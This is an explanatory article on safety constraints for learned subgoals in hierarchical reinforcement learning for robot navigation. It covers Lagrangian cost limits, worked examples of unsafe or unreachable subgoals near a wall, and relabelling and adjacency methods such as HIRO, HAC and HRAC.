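# Safety Constraints on Learned Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning

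## How does a hierarchical agent divide up navigation?

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an agent learns to make decisions on more than one time scale. For robot navigation, the agent usually has two learned parts. The subgoal policy picks an intermediate target, called a subgoal, which is normally a position a short way off. The controller issues the motor commands that move the robot towards it. After a fixed number of steps, the subgoal policy picks another subgoal, and this repeats until the robot reaches its final goal or runs out of time. This division makes long journeys easier to learn. Safety constraints on subgoals are intended to keep the robot away from walls, people and other hazards, which the hierarchy does not do by itself.

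### Why a distant goal is hard to learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step it observes the state of its environment (for a wheeled robot, its position, heading and speed, and the distances to nearby objects) and takes an action, such as a motor command. The environment then returns a reward and a new state. This setting is called a Markov decision process. A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. The agent rarely has this function, so a critic, generally a neural network, estimates it from experience. The policy improves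 by shifting towards actions that the critic rates highly.

A flat policy maps observations to actions without using subgoals. Suppose it must bring a robot to the far end of a building, with a sparse reward of 1 on arrival and 0 at every other step. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) distinguish two difficulties that apply here. Exploration is the problem of collecting useful experience, and credit assignment is the problem of working out which decisions led to the result.

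The first problem is exploration. A robot that picks a new random direction at every step drifts, on average, only about 32 step lengths from its start in 1,000 steps, because most of the moves cancel out. If the goal is 300 step lengths away, the robot will almost never reach it, so nearly every episode will return zero and the critic will have almost nothing to learn from. A robot that holds each random direction for 100 steps drifts about 316 step lengths in the same time. A large part of what a subgoal does is keep the robot on one course for many steps in this way.

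Suppose the robot does arrive once. Credit assignment is then the trouble, since any of the thousand commands might have mattered. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, gives the arithmetic for a drone whose controller acts every 0.03 seconds: a 30-second mission contains 1,000 primitive decisions, but only 10 if a higher level changes its intention every 3 seconds. With γ = 0.99, a reward that lies 1,000 decisions ahead has shrunk to about 0.00004 of its size, and one that lies 10 decisions ahead to about 0.9. (This gain depends on discounting once per high-level decision. Bista's own equations discount by γᵏ for a decision that lasts k steps, which shrinks the distant reward just as much as before. What remains is that news of the reward travels back to the start in ten jumps instead of a thousand.)

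In a building, the straight line to the final goal usually runs through walls, so a robot with a flat policy that is rewarded simply for getting closer to the goal tends to get stuck in the nearest corner. That reward would work in an open field. The straight line is a much better guide over a metre or two, and the two-level agent uses it only over about that distance.

### One episode of the two-level loop

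The notation below follows *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026), which presents the loop in its usual form before adding safety to it.

Let s be the state and g the final goal. Goals and subgoals are points in a goal space, which is smaller than the state space, and a known function φ maps any state to a point in it. For a wheeled robot, φ might keep the position on the floor and discard heading, speed and range readings. In our example, the robot starts at (0, 0) and its final goal is (12, 9), both in metres, and the subgoal interval k is 10 steps.

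At step 0 the subgoal policy takes s and g and picks a subgoal s_g, say the point (1.2, 0.9), which is 1.5 metres away. That subgoal now stands for ten steps. At each of them the controller takes s and s_g, but not g, and picks a motor action. For each action it earns the intrinsic reward

−||φ(s) − s_g||

which is minus the straight-line distance between the robot and the subgoal. ("Intrinsic" because the agent generates this reward itself; the reward that comes from the environment is the external one.) If the robot covers 0.15 metres a step along the line, and the agent scores the position after each step, the controller collects −1.35, then −1.20, and so on up to 0, which makes −6.75 in all. Standing still would have earned −15. At step 10 the subgoal policy picks a new subgoal from wherever the robot has got to, whether or not it reached the last one.

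Over those ten steps, the subgoal policy makes one decision. It learns from the starting state, the subgoal it picked, the total external reward over the interval (here zero, since the robot has not arrived) and the final state. An episode of 1,000 steps therefore gives the subgoal policy 100 decisions to learn from. The controller gets 1,000, and for nearly all of them the reward indicates whether the last move helped. *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the same two effects, a shorter planning horizon for the upper level and a dense learning signal for the lower level, among the reasons its two-level agent copes with sparse reward.

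Each level has its own objective. If R_i stands for the external reward summed over the i-th interval, the subgoal policy maximises

J_ex = the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

and the controller maximises

J_in = the expected sum of −||φ(s) − s_g|| over the steps of the current interval.

Under these formulas, the controller gets no reward for reaching the final goal. *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states that the low level has no direct access to the external reward. The controller is therefore rewarded for reaching a subgoal even if it lies in the wrong direction. The subgoal policy gets no reward when the robot reaches a subgoal, so it could pick a point inside a wall and still do well if heading for that point takes the robot somewhere useful. Neither level is rewarded for the path in between. Distance is measured in a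 straight line, so a subgoal one metre away behind a partition gives the same intrinsic reward as one a metre away across open floor.

Dividing up the task can reduce performance even without safety constraints. Klissarov and colleagues point out that an optimal policy can always be written in primitive actions alone, so a hierarchy cannot raise the best achievable reward and may lower it. Designers usually accept some loss of final performance so that the agent learns faster from less experience. If the division suits the task poorly, the agent can learn more slowly and also perform worse. Bista warns that bad subgoals, or a controller that does not reliably carry them out, can make the agent perform worse than a flat one, and that failures are hard to attribute because either the subgoal or the controller may be at fault.

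### From feudal managers to learned subgoals

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Dayan and Hinton described a hierarchy of "managers" for finding a goal in a maze, in which higher levels set tasks and lower levels carried them out. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into quarters again, and so on, and gave every region a manager. A manager could order the level below to move one region north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal within the current region. Only the lowest level moved the agent.

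The intrinsic reward above still follows their first principle, reward hiding. A manager rewards its sub-manager only for carrying out orders. A sub-manager that fails at its order gets no reward even if its moves served the manager's purpose, and one that succeeds gets its reward "even when the manager was mistaken in setting these sub-goals". Dayan and Hinton counted this as a strength, and it does speed up learning, because the lower levels can become competent at moving about long before the agent has found the goal. But it is a weakness for safety, because the same rule trains a lower level to carry out a harmful order as readily as a sensible one.

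On a maze of 32 by 32 squares, they compared the feudal system with flat Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each state. The feudal system learned more slowly at first, because it wasted many moves on orders that no sub-manager could fulfil, but much faster later. The same thing happened when they moved the goal. They cautioned that they had made little effort to tune either learner, so the learning curves are better evidence that the feudal system starts slower and later learns faster than of how large those differences are.

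*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gave the field its common mathematical framework, which is built on options. An option is a course of action that lasts for several steps. It consists of an initiation set (the states in which the agent may start it), a policy to follow while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. One example in the paper is a routine that docks a mobile robot with its battery charger. The agent may start it only where the charger is in sight, so the routine need not work anywhere else. An option may also time out after a set period, even if it has achieved nothing.

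A subgoal with a fixed interval fits this scheme. The subgoal identifies the option, the controller is its policy, and the interval k is its timeout. The initiation set, however, has largely dropped out. Klissarov and colleagues observe that researchers often assume an option can start anywhere and stops after a fixed number of steps. This is convenient, but the initiation set was the only part of the original definition where a designer could specify the states from which a manoeuvre is unavailable.

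Options in the 1999 sense were mostly a short list that someone had written in advance. Later methods let a learned policy pick any point in a continuous space as a subgoal. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, reports that most approaches still relied on a hand-defined subgoal space, such as positions in a maze, while newer ones used the state space directly or learned the subgoal space as well. So "learned subgoals" usually means that the agent learns which subgoal to pick from a given space, and much less often that it learns the space itself. One of the newer approaches, HIRO, from *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), gives a four-legged robot subgoals that specify the positions and orientations of all its joints, and renews them every few steps.

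By 2026 the idea had become textbook material. Bista treats options, skills, subtasks and subgoals as variants of one scheme in which the upper level chooses what to do and the lower level how to do it. He lists using large language models to propose subgoals as one current direction, and warns that these models may propose subgoals that are plausible but physically infeasible.

### Putting a limit on cost

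To say that a robot should reach its goal safely, one needs a second signal beside reward. The usual choice is a cost, for instance 1 for every step that the robot spends in a hazard zone (typically a strip around each obstacle) and 0 otherwise. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is a decision problem with both signals and a cost limit d. The agent must

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

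where J(π) is the expected return of the policy π and J_c(π) the expected total cost of an episode.

The constraint limits expected cost, so individual episodes can exceed d. With d = 10, a robot that avoids the hazard zone for nine episodes and spends 100 steps there in the tenth averages exactly 10 and satisfies the constraint. Bista therefore distinguishes expected-cost safety from the stricter requirement that the robot never leave a safe set of states, which calls for other methods. Gorbov and colleagues write the cost as a plain sum, so d is a number of steps, whereas Bista discounts cost like reward. With γ = 0.99, a step in the hazard zone at step 500 then counts for less than 0.01 of one at the start.

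Why not fold the cost into the reward as a penalty? Because someone has to set its size in advance. Bista's example is a collision penalty of −100, which an agent will still accept if it expects to gain more than that elsewhere. The Lagrangian method makes the size of the penalty something that the agent learns. The policy maximises

J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

and after each round of experience the weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, changes by the rule

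λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d))

where η is a small step size. Above the limit λ rises, below it λ falls, and it never goes negative, so the agent never gains by incurring cost. Bista describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint.

A small invented case shows the price at work. A robot has a short route worth a return of 20, which takes it through a hazard zone for 30 steps, and a long route worth 10 with no cost. The limit d is 10 and η is 0.01. In each round the robot takes the route with the higher return minus λ times cost. (The remaining term, λd, is the same for both routes.)

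| Round | λ at start | Short route, 20 − 30λ | Long route | Route taken | Cost | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 20 | 10 | short | 30 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 14 | 10 | short | 30 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 8 | 10 | long | 0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 11 | 10 | short | 30 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | long | 0 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 8 | 10 | long | 0 | 0.3 |

Rounds 4 to 6 then repeat forever. The average cost over each cycle is exactly 10, so the robot meets its limit on average while still going through the hazard zone every third round. Real policies change gradually and need not swing this sharply, but they have the same tendency. Bista notes that a multiplier that reacts too slowly allows violations, and one that reacts too strongly makes the policy overcautious. The method also provides no guarantees for the early rounds, when λ is still rising.

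A standard two-level agent has none of this machinery. Gorbov and colleagues build their safe method, ITES, on an agent called HRAC, and they write out HRAC's training losses. The subgoal policy's loss contains the estimated external return and a term that keeps subgoals close by. The controller's loss contains only the estimated intrinsic return, so neither loss includes cost. They say that HRAC and the related agents HIRO and HAC either assume safe subgoals or depend on a carefully engineered reward.

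Suppose our robot spends four steps in a hazard zone on its way to (1.2, 0.9), incurring a safety cost of 4. The external reward is still 0 and the intrinsic reward depends only on distance, so neither policy is trained to avoid the zone next time. A designer can subtract a collision penalty from the external reward, but that penalty goes only to the subgoal policy, summed over ten steps, and not to the controller that steered the robot.

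Gorbov and colleagues therefore define the safe version as jointly maximising J_ex and J_in while keeping the expected cost J_c at or below d. J_c depends on both policies. Those four steps may come from a subgoal inside the hazard zone or from a controller that cut a corner on the way to a harmless subgoal, and the constraint alone does not determine which policy should change.

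## How can a badly chosen subgoal cause harm?

A subgoal can cause harm in three ways, all of which can occur around a single wall. It may lie in a hazard zone, so that even a perfect controller enters the zone to reach it. It may be out of the controller's reach, and the robot then pushes against whatever blocks it until it receives the next subgoal. Or the subgoal may be safe and reachable, but the path to it runs through a hazard zone.

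### One wall and four subgoals

A thin wall runs along the line y = 2 from x = −10 to x = 3, with distances in metres. The hazard zone is everything within 0.4 of the wall, and each step that ends there incurs a safety cost of 1. The robot is a point that can move up to 0.5 in any direction per step. It starts at (0, 0), and its final goal is (0, 4), directly across the wall. The subgoal interval is k = 10 steps, and the controller receives the standard distance-based intrinsic reward.

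| Move | Where the robot ends up | Cost | Distance left to the final goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to A (0, 1.8) | at A | 7 | 2.2 |
| Start to B (0, 3) | against the wall at (0, 2) | 7 | 2.0 |
| Start to C (3.6, 0.6) | at C | 0 | 4.95 |
| C to D (2.8, 3) | at D | 1 | 2.97 |

Subgoal A lies 0.2 short of the wall. The robot arrives on its fourth step and stays there, so it is in the hazard zone from step 4 to step 10. A standard subgoal policy can pick such a point. *OASIS* (Hajizadeh, Pourrafi Arabani and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation system in which a learned policy picks subgoals up to 1.35 metres away. The software adjusts the requested point before the controller receives it, so that the endpoint never lies inside a static obstacle or the margin around it. This is a precaution and does not show how often a trained policy picks an unsafe point.

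Subgoal B is a metre behind the wall and well outside the hazard zone, so it would pass any check of its position alone. The shortest path to it goes round the end of the wall and is about 6.8 metres long, or 7.7 metres if the robot avoids the hazard zone. The robot covers at most 5 metres in ten steps, so it can't reach B in that time. A controller that minimises straight-line distance to B drives the robot up to the wall in four steps and presses it against the wall until the interval ends.

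More training would not fix this, because the controller's own reward favours pressing against the wall. Doing so earns −13 over the interval (the robot is 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5 metres from B, then 1.0 metre away for seven steps). Setting off round the wall earns about −26, since the robot spends eight of the ten steps at least 2.5 metres from B. The detour would earn more than pressing against the wall only if the interval lasted 26 steps or more.

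Gorbov and colleagues encountered this failure in training. Their subgoal policy, guided only by a safety classifier, could choose safe points behind an obstacle. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the same outcome in mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, which stops partway when obstacles, distance or limited skill put a subgoal out of reach. The paper measures success but not safety violations, so it does not show how much harm this causes, though a robot stopped by an obstacle will usually be right beside it.

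Subgoal C is 3.65 metres away across open floor, and the robot reaches it in eight steps at no cost. D is 2.53 metres from C and a metre from the wall. Both points are safe and within reach, but the straight line between them passes 0.13 metres from the end of the wall. The robot travels about three-quarters of a metre through the hazard zone, but the cost is only 1 because just one of its steps happens to end there. A low cost does not always mean a small danger. A real robot more than about 25 centimetres wide would hit the wall here, whereas a considerably wider one would touch nothing at A, where the cost was 7.

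Agents also take unsafe paths in experiments. Gorbov and colleagues give the example of a robot that accelerates too hard on its way to a safe subgoal. In a C-shaped maze, they also trained a version of their agent with safety terms in the subgoal policy but not in the controller. Its safety cost varied more than the full agent's, which they attributed to violations on the way to safe subgoals. Hwang and colleagues' robot repeatedly took the shortest route through a narrow corridor beside a wall and often failed there. Their planner's measure of distance did not account for collisions or getting stuck.

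### Why training may keep these choices

The first obstacle to weeding out A and B by trial and error is the reward for progress. Many designers reward the robot for getting closer to the final goal, as Hajizadeh and colleagues do alongside penalties for collisions. On the map, A brings the robot 1.8 metres closer to the goal and B brings it 2.0 metres closer. C, the only harmless choice, takes it 0.95 metres further away, so after one interval it looks like the worst of the three.

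The route through C and D is better in the end, because it gains the full 4 metres, while the robot at the wall never gains more than 2. The critic can learn this only from episodes in which the robot went to C, then to D, and then on towards the goal. Until it has been trained on such episodes, its estimates favour the wall.

The controller also changes during training, so old experience goes out of date. Many agents store past transitions in a replay buffer and keep learning from them long afterwards. Suppose an early, clumsy controller covers only 0.15 a step. When the subgoal policy picks A, the robot gets as far as (0, 1.5) in ten steps, which is outside the hazard zone, so the buffer records A with a cost of 0. After a few more hours of training, the controller covers 0.5 a step and the same choice has a cost of 7, so the controller's improvement has made the subgoal more dangerous.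 Early records can also make a subgoal look worse than it later proves to be. At 0.2 a step, the robot can't reach C, so the buffer records C as a failure, even though it later works every time.

Hindsight relabelling, a common technique for sparse rewards, can also make failed attempts misleading. When the robot misses its target, the training code rewrites the record as though the place where it ended up had been the target. This helps train the controller, because the robot did find a way to that place, but it removes the failure from the subgoal policy's training data. If the robot sets out for B and stops at (0, 2), the new record says that the agent chose (0, 2) and got there, so a point on the wall counts as a success.

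Hwang and colleagues argue that relabelling at the upper level makes the policy repeatedly choose ineffective subgoals, and that the same subgoal can then lead to widely varying results, which makes learning unstable. When they restored conventional relabelling in their agent, the agent failed to learn at all on a maze where the robot has to collect two keys. This supports their argument, but the variant also dropped their rule that the robot must reach each subgoal, so relabelling may not be the whole cause.

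### Which level is responsible?

A reasonable way to decide which level is at fault is to hold one fixed and ask whether the other could have avoided the harm while still doing its job. The subgoal policy is at fault for A, because no controller can reach that point without entering the hazard zone. It is also at fault for B, because no controller can get there in ten steps, and a careful one can at best wait at a safe distance.

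On the leg from C to D, by contrast, either level could have prevented the violation. The controller could have taken a wider path around the end of the wall, which would have added only about 0.06 to a journey of 2.53. Or the subgoal policy could have picked (3.6, 3) instead of D, and the straight line from C would have stayed 0.6 from the wall. I would put the main responsibility on the controller, because the wider path adds so little distance and the subgoal itself was sound. But if a controller is known to cut corners, there is good reason for the subgoal policy to allow for it.

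Researchers can run the same test on a trained agent by replacing one of its parts. *Mind the Gap* (2026) does so for a hierarchical planner built on a learned world model (a network that predicts the results of actions), in an object-pushing task. When targets taken from recorded future states replaced the planner's own subgoals, the same lower level succeeded in 73.3% of attempts. The paper concludes that the main weakness was the quality of the subgoals. The upper level tended to pick plans that scored well at their final step but gave the lower level no useful intermediate targets. Even with good targets, about a quarter of attempts failed, so the lower level also had faults. The task does not involve navigation or a safety cost.

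The *OASIS* experiments address this question more directly. Their controller uses model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a short sequence of future actions and executes the first, under constraints meant to keep the robot clear of obstacles. Hajizadeh and colleagues kept this controller the same and varied its target. When it headed straight for the final goal, 31.2% of 500 simulated episodes ended with the robot colliding or leaving the permitted area. The rate was 23.2% and 25.0% with two simpler versions of the learned subgoal policy, and 19.2% with the full version. The gap between 19.2% and 23.2% is only 20 episodes, and each learned policy was the best of three training runs, so the exact ranking may not be reliable. Still, the choice of target clearly affects how often these failures occur, even when the controller has its own safety constraints.

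It is harder to tell which level caused a failure when the two levels have adapted to each other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a subgoal policy may learn strange behaviour to compensate for an unreliable controller, and it advises testing the controller separately before blaming the upper level. Suppose a faulty controller always stops the robot 0.3 short. To get the robot to (0, 1.5), the subgoal policy will learn to set the subgoal at (0, 1.8), which is subgoal A. This causes no harm until an engineer repairs the controller, but from then on the robot drives into the hazard zone.

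Designers have assigned responsibility for safety to opposite levels of the hierarchy. In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024), a planner decides which rooms the agent should pass through, and its only objective is to reach the target. The low-level policies, one for each room and exit, handle avoiding danger inside each room. This works partly because the planner can choose only from exits that exist, so it cannot choose a point behind a wall.

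In *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2023) enforce the cost limit at the top level of the hierarchy. Their lower-level controller learns to move between nearby points without regard to cost, and a separate estimate predicts the cost of each leg. A search procedure then assembles the route and rejects any leg that would take the total cost over the limit. This method would count the cost of the corner on the leg from C to D, whereas a check on the two endpoints would count no cost.

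### If only the controller pays for violations

Suppose a designer subtracts 0.5 from the controller's reward for every step in the hazard zone and leaves the subgoal policy's objective unchanged. This works on the leg from C to D because going around the zone reduces the controller's intrinsic reward by at most about 0.3 over the interval, which is less than the penalty it avoids.

With subgoals A and B, the robot gets stuck. When heading for A, the controller stops just outside the zone, at about (0, 1.6), because staying 0.2 short of the subgoal loses 0.2 reward per step, while entering the zone would lose 0.5. It stops at the same place when heading for B, because moving up to the wall would gain only 0.4 per step, less than the 0.5 lost by entering the zone. The safety cost falls to zero, but the robot stays in front of the wall for as long as the subgoal policy keeps picking A or B.

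Training does little to change the subgoal policy, because the policy does not receive the penalty and treats the controller as part of the environment. It cannot distinguish a controller that has halted for safety from one that is slow or broken. If the only reward is for arrival, the policy receives zero for A, for B and for most other choices. If the penalty is weaker, below 0.2 a step, the controller goes all the way to A, and a subgoal policy with a progress reward receives more for the violation (1.8) than for stopping outside the zone (1.6).

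The obvious answer is to penalise the subgoal policy too. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey, describes a method that does this whenever the controller collides or runs out of time before reaching the subgoal. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), another survey, covers an agent whose controller has a safety layer that replaces risky actions, and whose subgoal policy learns to choose targets that rarely trigger that layer. A rule of this kind would penalise the subgoal policy for choosing either A or B.

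However, a penalty alone may not be enough. Hajizadeh and colleagues trained one version of their subgoal policy with a penalty for intervals in which the controller's optimiser failed to find an acceptable solution. Averaged over three training runs, this version reached the goal in 69.9% of episodes, compared with 71.6% for a version without the penalty. Success rose to 76.5% when the policy kept the penalty and was also told at each decision whether the optimiser had failed during the previous interval. Plausibly, the penalty-only policy was penalised for failures that it had no good way to predict from its observations. These were optimiser failures rather than steps in a hazard zone, so the result applies to cost only by analogy.

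### Subgoals that are too cautious

Penalizing the subgoal policy too heavily for cost leads to the opposite error. On the map, the safest subgoal at the start is (0, 0), where the robot already is. It has zero cost, and a robot that never moves meets any cost limit. C also has zero cost, but it takes the robot away from its final goal. If the cost penalty is large and the reward for reaching the goal is small, the policy has little incentive to risk the trip.

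Narrow passages make this worse. Suppose a second wall continues along y = 2 from x = 3.7 onwards, leaving a doorway 0.7 wide. Every point in the doorway is within 0.35 of a wall, so every route through it enters the hazard zone. Driving straight through the middle incurs a cost of at most 1, so the task is easy with a cost limit of 1. But a subgoal policy that rejects every leg with any predicted cost will never reach the goal.

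The clearest published cases of agents that stand still involve flat policies. Gorbov and colleagues tested three flat safe-learning methods in the C-shaped maze, with a limit of 25 hazardous steps an episode. CUP, FOCOPS and SafeDreamer averaged 6.8, 19.4 and 13 hazardous steps, all under the limit, but none of them ever reached the goal. Gorbov and colleagues attribute the low averages mainly to the robots staying where they were. These results show that a limit on hazardous steps does not prevent an agent from doing nothing, but they do not show how often subgoal policies also stand still.

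The evidence on subgoal policies is thinner. Hwang and colleagues end the training episode with no further reward whenever the robot misses a subgoal. They acknowledge that this can make the agent conservative, because it learns to avoid whole regions where it once failed, but they do not measure the effect directly. To counter it, they added a separate exploration policy that sends the robot to rarely visited places, and the agent did worse on the two-key maze without it.

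## How are subgoals kept within the controller's reach?

Subgoal B, the point a metre behind the wall, fails because the robot cannot get round to it in ten steps. Since at least 2017, researchers have tried to stop agents from choosing unreachable subgoals, mainly because they waste training time. Some methods correct or penalise the record of a missed subgoal, and others estimate in advance which places are near enough. None of the methods below uses a safety cost, although ITES adds its safety terms to one of them, HRAC.

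### Relabelling old subgoals

HIRO, the agent in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, repairs old experience. The subgoals and movements in its replay buffer stop matching as the controller improves, so HIRO keeps the movements and replaces each subgoal with one that would make the present controller act as the old one did. It gives each candidate g̃ the score

−½ Σ ||aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃)||²

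where aᵢ is the action on record for state sᵢ, and μ(sᵢ, g̃) is the action that the present controller would take there with g̃ as its subgoal. The sum runs over the whole interval, and the candidate with the highest score becomes the new label. There are ten candidates: the original subgoal, the point where the robot ended up, and eight random points around that endpoint.

The slow early controller, for example, headed for A, just short of the wall, at 0.15 metres a step and got only as far as (0, 1.5). The present controller moves 0.5 metres a step. Subgoal A scores −0.60 and (0, 1.5) scores −0.49, so HIRO removes A from the record, and with it the false impression that A has no cost. But a random candidate at (0, 1.2) would score −0.42, so HIRO would choose it instead. The record would then pair (0, 1.2) with an arrival at (0, 1.5), even though the present controller would stop 0.3 metres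 earlier.

If the robot presses against the wall on its way to subgoal B and the controller has not changed since, the attempt keeps B as its label, because only a subgoal beyond the wall would make the controller keep pushing. The subgoal policy can therefore learn that choosing B leaves the robot stuck at the wall. It could not learn this if the code had relabelled the attempt as a success at reaching the wall.

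With HIRO, a simulated four-legged robot reached the end of a U-shaped maze in 99% of attempts, averaged over the best policies from ten training runs. It succeeded in 66% of attempts when it had to push a block into a chasm and walk across it. A version without relabelling generally did quite well too, but was clearly worse on the tasks with movable blocks. On a task of gathering apples, HIRO did worse than a version whose controller finished training before the subgoal policy started, and the paper concludes that the correction is "still not perfect".

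Relabelling does not stop the policy from trying B. In the experiments of *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, HIRO's only limit on new subgoals was a cap of 10 units in each direction. On the wall map, B is 3 metres from the start and C, the harmless detour, is 3.65 metres away, so a cap on straight-line distance that excluded B would also exclude C.

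### Testing subgoals by trying them

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) introduced HAC, an agent in which each level gives the one below it at most H attempts at each subgoal. With two levels, H serves as the subgoal interval. When the robot misses a subgoal, HAC replaces that subgoal in the record with the point the robot reached. This trains the subgoal policy as though the controller were already perfect, so the policy can learn while the controller is still changing.

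The upper level's reward must then be independent of the path, because nobody knows which path a perfect controller would have taken. Levy and colleagues give a reward of −1 for each subgoal that does not bring the robot to the final goal and 0 for one that does. A cost for steps in a hazard zone depends on the path, so including it in these records would break the rule.

Relabelled records show only subgoals that the robot reached, so the critic has no data on B and may overrate it. HAC addresses this with subgoal testing, which *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (2020) summarises. If the present controller cannot reach the subgoal within H attempts, the training code adds a record of the original subgoal with a penalty. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Furniture Layout in Virtual Indoor Scenes* (2022), which borrows the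 technique, specifies that the current lower-level policy must make the attempt. The controller normally adds random noise to its actions to explore, and a miss caused by noise would count against a good subgoal.

This kind of test measures what the current controller can do, which determines whether a subgoal is reachable. But if the controller was once too slow to reach C, the penalty for C stays in the replay buffer after the controller improves. The agent also has to try a subgoal to learn that it is bad, which on the wall map means driving into the wall.

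Evidence on which kind of relabelling works better is mixed. Levy and colleagues report that HAC outperformed HIRO on three simulated robotics tasks. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared relabelling methods on a U-shaped maze, averaged over five runs, and found that both HIRO's and HAC's sped up learning, but HIRO's did better. The two results are compatible because Levy and colleagues compared whole agents, not just their relabelling methods.

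### Learning which places lie within k steps

HRAC estimates which subgoals are within reach before the robot sets out. It starts from the shortest transition distance, d(s, s′), the expected number of steps from state s to state s′ under the fastest policy. The k-step adjacent region of s contains every subgoal for which this distance is at most k. On the wall map, B is 3 metres from the start in a straight line but 14 steps away by the shortest route, so it lies outside the ten-step region.

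Computing this distance exactly is about as hard as learning a perfect controller. *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals* therefore settles for a yes-or-no answer, which the agent learns in three stages:

1. The agent divides the floor into cells and keeps a table with one entry for each pair of cells that it has visited. Every entry for two different cells starts at 0. It becomes 1 when the robot gets from one cell to the other within k steps on any recorded journey. Journeys from all stages of training count, so the table combines the abilities of many past controllers.
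2. A neural network ψ, the adjacency network, turns each position into a list of 32 numbers, called an embedding. Training arranges the embeddings so that positions within k steps of each other lie close together and other pairs lie further apart.
3. The subgoal policy incurs a penalty when the embedding of its subgoal is too far from that of the robot's present position.

The second stage uses a contrastive loss, a training objective that pulls some pairs together and pushes others apart. If D = ||ψ(gᵢ) − ψ(gⱼ)|| is the distance between two embeddings, the loss is the average over pairs of

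l · max(D − ε, 0) + (1 − l) · max(ε + δ − D, 0)

where l is the table entry for the pair, ε is the radius that stands for k steps, and δ leaves a gap between the two groups. In the experiments, ε was 1 and δ was 0.2. A pair within reach adds nothing to the loss if its embeddings are at most 1 apart, and a pair out of reach adds nothing if they are at least 1.2 apart. If the network places a reachable pair 1.5 apart, that pair adds 0.5. An unreachable pair at a distance of 0.7 also adds 0.5.

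The penalty on the subgoal policy, called the adjacency loss, is proportional to

max(||ψ(φ(s)) − ψ(s_g)|| − ε, 0)

and HRAC multiplies it by a weight, which was 20 in the experiments. It is zero anywhere inside the region and grows with distance outside it. The network stays fixed during this update, so the slope of the penalty shows the policy which way to move the subgoal. A plain penalty of −1 for every subgoal outside the region provides no such direction, and a version of the agent trained that way did worse. The adjacency loss is still a soft constraint. The policy can choose a distant subgoal if its estimated return is high enough, whereas some agents for crowds mask infeasible subgoals so that the policy cannot choose them at all.

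Reward curves averaged over five runs show that HRAC matched HIRO on one of five simulated tasks, a maze with frequent rewards, and did better on the other four. These curves don't measure safety. One task gives +1 for each apple and −1 for each bomb, so a higher score could mean more apples rather than fewer bombs.

### Does the restriction rule out the best route?

*Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals* proves that, under three conditions, limiting subgoals to those within the controller's reach does not exclude any that the best policy needs. Actions must have no random effects, the robot must be able to get from any state to any other, and the controller must always take a path with the fewest steps.

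If the best subgoal is more than k steps away, the controller will cover only the first k steps of a shortest path to it before the interval ends. If the point it reaches at step k were the subgoal instead, the controller would take the same k actions and the robot would end up in the same place, because the first part of a shortest path is itself a shortest path. Replacing the subgoal this way at every interval gives the same journey and the same total reward.

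The shortest path to B runs to the end of the wall at (3, 2) and back along the far side. After ten steps the robot is at about (1.7, 2.4), so that point can replace B as the subgoal. The substitution also preserves the cost of the journey. The robot still goes right round the tip of the wall and spends about four steps in the hazard zone, because the theorem assumes a controller that minimises steps regardless of what is beside the path.

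HRAC's actual controller does not meet the third condition. For the subgoal (1.7, 2.4), its intrinsic reward, which is based on straight-line distance, totals about −10 for pressing against the near side of the wall and about −13 for going around it. A fully trained controller would therefore press against the wall, even though the subgoal is in the ten-step region. HAC would reject this subgoal because it tests subgoals with the current controller, while HRAC's definition of the region uses the best possible policy.

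The second condition also matters for safety. A robot that tips over or breaks in a collision cannot return to where it was, so the theorem does not cover tasks where irreversible damage can occur.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the first condition and derived a limit on how much return the restriction can lose when actions have random effects. Their bound simplifies to

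μₖ k R_max / (2(1 − γ)²)

where R_max is the largest reward for one step. The term μₖ measures how unreliably even an ideal controller reaches nearby subgoals. It compares two ways of choosing a subgoal: aiming for a given point, and aiming for one of the places where an attempt at that point might end. μₖ is the largest resulting difference in the probability of arriving at any state. Without randomness it is 0, and the restriction loses nothing.

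This bound is loose. No policy can have a value above k R_max / (1 − γ), so the bound amounts to a fraction μₖ / (2(1 − γ)) of the largest possible value. With γ = 0.99, as in HRAC's 2020 experiments, that fraction is 50μₖ, so the bound allows the loss of all of that value once μₖ exceeds 0.02. The experimental results are more encouraging, since HRAC's final performance stayed similar on two of the tasks when its designers added random shifts to the robot's position at every step, with a standard deviation of up to 0.1.

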